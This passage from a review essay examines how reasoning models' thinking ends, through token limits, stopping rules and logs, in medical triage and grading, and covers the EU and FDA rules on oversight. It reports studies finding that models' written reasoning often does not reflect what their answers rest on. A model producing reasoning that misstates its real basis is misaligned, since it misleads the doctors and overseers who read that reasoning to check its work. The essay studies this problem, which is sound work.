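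That threshold would raise many false alarms. If lengths in each group followed a bell curve with the reported averages and spreads, about 24 correct answers and 5 wrong ones would exceed it. A doctor who checked every trace above the threshold would find an error in roughly one of six and miss about two of the seven errors. These numbers are very rough because there were only seven wrong answers. Hard questions probably produce both long traces and errors, so cutting the traces short would not necessarily prevent the errors.

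Length is an even worse guide for comparing models. *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning* compared six versions of a medical model. Two had the same accuracy, 41.67%, although one typically wrote 2,435 tokens and the other 3,700.

#### When the limit arrives before the answer

A token limit can make thinking look harmful when the model has only failed to deliver its answer. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) adapted the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 to maternal and child health and tested it on 217 pairs of cases in which different details should lead to different diagnoses. The model could write up to 3,000 tokens, and in 94 of the 434 cases it gave no usable answer. The software then ended the thinking and asked for a diagnosis.

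| Procedure | Pairs with both diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| No thinking | 53.5% |
| Thinking, with missing answers counted as wrong | 45.2% |
| Thinking, with a request for any missing answer | 63.6% |

Thinking raised accuracy by 10 points with the request, but without it a hospital would have concluded that thinking lowered accuracy by 8 points. Raising the 3,000-token limit would have been a poor substitute for the request, since the last 1,000 tokens had added a usable answer in only eight cases.

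The model had often named a diagnosis before the software interrupted it. Adewuyi and colleagues used fixed rules to look for statements that committed to a diagnosis, and found such a statement in 75 of the 94 unfinished responses. In 67 of those, the model gave the same diagnosis when the software prompted it for one.

But an automated judge accepted only 41 of the 75 stated diagnoses, so a stated diagnosis was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. In one case, the model named juvenile arthritis in its trace but then correctly answered osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. The last diagnosis in an interrupted trace usually matches the answer the model would give, but a doctor should not treat it as a finished judgement.

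### Grading and tutoring

The education studies described here compare settings for reasoning effort, but none measures whether a model stopped before or after its judgement had settled. In grading, the benefit of extra effort depends on the model. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) measured how well the models' scores agreed with reference scores, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Gemini 3 Flash Preview improved from 0.713 with minimal reasoning to 0.782 with medium, then levelled off. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stayed between 0.788 and 0.794 at every setting. Two small GPT-5.4 models did better with no reasoning than with a little.

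*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found the same contrast. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass-or-fail decisions matched the reference 84% of the time with either about 2,400 or 10,400 reasoning tokens. Using more tokens raised the cost from $7 to $29 and changed ten of its 200 decisions, but those changes cancelled out. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the reference rose from 72% to 84% with more reasoning effort.

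Ten changed decisions matter to students even if the average stays the same. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) measured this by having models grade the same answers repeatedly. More effort made the scores more repeatable without changing their average. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the standard deviation between repeated grades fell from 0.080 of full marks at low effort to 0.038 at high effort. On a 50-mark test, that is 4 marks compared with about 2, a difference that could decide whether a student near the pass mark passes.

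*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) found that models answering several exam questions in one go spent less reasoning on the later ones, even after accounting for difficulty. If the same happens in grading, a teacher who submits 30 essays in one prompt may get less careful grades for the last few. Submitting each essay separately would avoid this risk.

Tutoring research mainly examines what the student sees. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) compared replies from expert tutors, novice tutors and seven models to the same student errors. The larger models came close to the experts' average quality, and replies that pressed students for accuracy and reasoning tended to get higher ratings. The study did not examine the length of a model's hidden thinking.

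A model's trace is also a poor guide to how a student would think. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, compared 630 remarks by people solving chemistry problems with GPT-4.1's imitations of them. The imitations were too coherent, too wordy and too similar to one another. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using any model's reasoning to predict where a student will get stuck or give up.

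### What do the rules require?

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, before reasoning models became widely known, and the articles on logs, transparency, oversight and explanation do not mention the end of a model's reasoning. They set duties for "high-risk" systems, which include systems that prioritise emergency patients, decide on admission to schools or evaluate what students have learned. Four of these articles could still bear on a stop:

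| Article | What it requires | How it could apply to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 12: logs | The system must automatically record events that help people trace and monitor how it works | The log could state what ended the thinking, but the article does not ask for this |
| 13: transparency | The organisation using the system must be able to interpret its output and use it properly | The instructions could state the token limit and how it affects accuracy |
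| 14: human oversight | People must be able to disregard the output and interrupt the system | The "stop" button in this article halts the whole system, so it is not a way to end the thinking and get an answer |
| 86: explanation | Some people affected by a decision can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were | A forced stop might be relevant, but the article does not ask for the cause inside the network |

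Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency triage and student evaluation, but not medical devices that count as high-risk only because they are regulated products.

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a European industry federation, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Shumaker, lists education among the uses with the 2027 date.

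AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, notes that the postponement does not cover the transparency duties of providers whose systems interact directly with people. A company that offers an AI tutor must therefore already make sure students know they are dealing with an AI.

#### Clinical software in the United States

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software must enable health professionals to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency, which regulates medical devices, interprets the law. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and is not binding.

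According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that, to meet this condition, the software or its labelling state the intended use, the intended patients, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developer built and validated the algorithm. These facts describe the product in general, so a doctor would not learn from them that the model reached a token limit while processing a particular patient's case.

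Triage software is unlikely to qualify for the exemption. According to National Law Review, the FDA considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a professional can really review the basis for a recommendation. A nurse with two minutes to decide, for example, cannot check 3,000 tokens of reasoning. The exemption also covers only recommendations to health professionals, so software that advises patients directly does not qualify.

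In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. Under its guiding principles, developers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The phrase "when available" allows for devices whose logic nobody can explain.

#### Guidance for schools

In the 2025 version of *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Education*, England's Department for Education allows teachers to use generative AI but holds them and their schools responsible for the quality and content of the final documents. A teacher who uses a reasoning model for grading can meet that responsibility by checking the grade against the student's work, without knowing why the model stopped thinking.

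### Explanation or validation?

Regulators ask for both a reviewable basis and evidence of performance, which reflects an old dispute. Some people argue that doctors should use an AI system only if they can understand its reasoning, while others argue that thorough testing is enough.

Alex John London (2019) made an influential case for relying on testing in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, because experience and trials showed that it worked. Explanations in medicine have often been wrong, and treatments based on convincing theories have harmed patients. London's argument implies that if a model's stopping rule has proved safe on thousands of relevant cases, doctors can use it without knowing how it works inside the model.

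Testing can miss a dangerous error if the test data contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model trained on hospital records that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The records were accurate, but these patients had survived because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. A model that used this pattern to send them home would have scored well on the hospital's records. The researchers noticed the problem because one of their models consisted of readable rules. They decided against using a more accurate neural network that might have learned the same pattern undetected.

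This is a strong argument for explanations that accurately describe what a system computes, which a reasoning trace may not do. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinically important details in medical exam questions and checked whether 14 models mentioned the new detail or changed their answer. The models whose reasoning they could read did neither in 72.9% of cases. For example, when "acute" mountain sickness was changed to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form.

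Two clinicians found that the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of the altered questions they reviewed, so the unchanged answers are not themselves a failure. A model might also take a detail into account without mentioning it. Most of the models were not reasoning models. The rate was 80% for one medical reasoning model and 51% for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. But corrupting the written reasoning left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the answers often did not depend on it. A doctor who reads that reasoning to check the basis for an answer may therefore not learn what the answer was based on.

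Even an unreliable trace can expose an error. Moëll and colleagues found that in one of the seven questions DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, the trace reached the correct cause of a baby's vomiting, but the model then output a different option. A doctor who saw only the answer would have had no warning of the error. But a long, fluent trace can also make a wrong answer more convincing, and we can't tell from one case which effect is more common.

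For stopping, validation should come before explanation. A hospital can measure how many correct answers it loses to its token limit, and no current explanation of a stop is good enough to replace that measurement. Explanation has a narrower use, which is to help the hospital find unusual cases to add to its tests. For example, it could reveal that a model stops when it has written a certain phrase. Caruana and colleagues' discovery was useful in the same way, because it showed where good test results could not be trusted.

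### A triage question

An invented case shows what a reviewer could learn from a good record. A 58-year-old woman with diabetes tells a hospital's online service that she has had nausea, sweating and an ache between her shoulder blades since the morning. An open-weight model advises her to see her family doctor within three days. She should go to an emergency department instead, because people with diabetes can have a heart attack without typical chest pain.

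The hospital uses a stopping rule that forces a trial answer every 128 tokens and ends the thinking when the model's confidence reaches 0.95. Its record contains five entries:

| Entry | Value | What it supports | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ended the thinking | The stopping rule, at token 640, with a confidence of 0.96 | The software forced the stop | Whether stopping there did harm |
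| Trial answers | Family doctor, family doctor, emergency, family doctor, family doctor | The model's answer changed around token 384 | Why it changed, or which answer was right |
| Stop margin | −7 | The model was very unlikely to stop there by itself | Whether it needed to think more |
| Probe reading | "Settled"; 4% of such readings in tests were too early | The answer probably would not have changed | Whether this case was one of the 4% |
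| Ten continuations from token 640 | Seven family doctor, three emergency | More thinking could have changed the advice | What the model would have done in the original run |

The first entry shows that the hospital's threshold ended the thinking, so the hospital is responsible for the timing.

The reviewer can use the trial answers to choose which passages to read. Something between tokens 256 and 384 made the model favour an emergency, and something after that made it change back. The text of those passages may not show the real reason for either change. A single deviating answer can also be noise, which Datta and colleagues found in most traces.

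A stop margin of −7 means the stop token was about 1,100 times less likely than the leading token. Models often continue long after their answer has settled, so this margin does not show that the answer was still uncertain.

The hospital needs to know the probe's error rate for each type of patient. Suppose it tested the probe on 1,000 cases in which the probe reported a settled answer, and 40 of those reports were too early. If 50 of the patients were emergencies and they accounted for half of the errors, the probe was wrong for 40% of the emergencies and about 2% of everyone else. The overall error rate of 4% would be very misleading for an emergency patient.

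The ten continuations come closest to showing whether the stop mattered, but with three changed answers out of ten, the true rate of change could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The reviewer should also draw ten answers at token 640 without further thinking. If three of those also said "emergency", the changed answers would come from random sampling, not from the extra thinking. The majority answer can also be wrong, since seven of the ten continuations repeated the dangerous advice.

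The record makes this stop traceable, but it doesn't show that the model never asked whether the woman was short of breath or whether the ache had spread to her arm or jaw, which may be the most important failure. Handler and colleagues found the most premature closure in cases like hers, with missing context and no obviously alarming words. A sixth entry should therefore list the questions the model asked and the information it lacked. The hospital could also change its rule so that a single trial answer of "emergency" prevents an early stop and alerts a nurse. Some alerts would be false alarms, but a needless call from a nurse does far less harm than a missed heart attack.

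With a commercial model, the hospital would usually have no stop margin or probe reading, and if the provider hides the trace, the hospital cannot continue it from where it stopped. It could ask the same question ten times from the beginning, which would show how consistent the model's answers are but not how this stop affected the answer.

### What would a teacher need instead?

A teacher can judge a grade without the internal measurements, because the student's work is available and a disputed grade can usually wait a day. The teacher needs the points awarded under each rubric criterion and the passage that earned or lost them. The grading software should also report whether the model reached its token limit, because a model that did may have graded the last part of a long essay hastily or not at all.

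A second, independent grading is more useful than a stop margin. Suppose the pass mark is 25 out of 50 and a student gets 24. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Luna's grades for the same essay have a standard deviation of 4 marks, so another grading could easily give 27. The school could have the model grade every essay twice and send the essay to a teacher if the two grades differ by more than 3 marks or if either is close to the pass mark. It should also compare a sample of the model's grades with its teachers' grades, because two gradings by the same model can agree and both be wrong.

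A teacher needs to know when an AI tutor stopped helping the student, which is separate from when the model stopped thinking. The model may think for 5,000 tokens and then give a one-line hint, or think briefly and give away the whole solution. A useful log would record what the student had tried, how many hints the tutor gave, whether it revealed the answer, and whether the student could then solve a similar problem alone.
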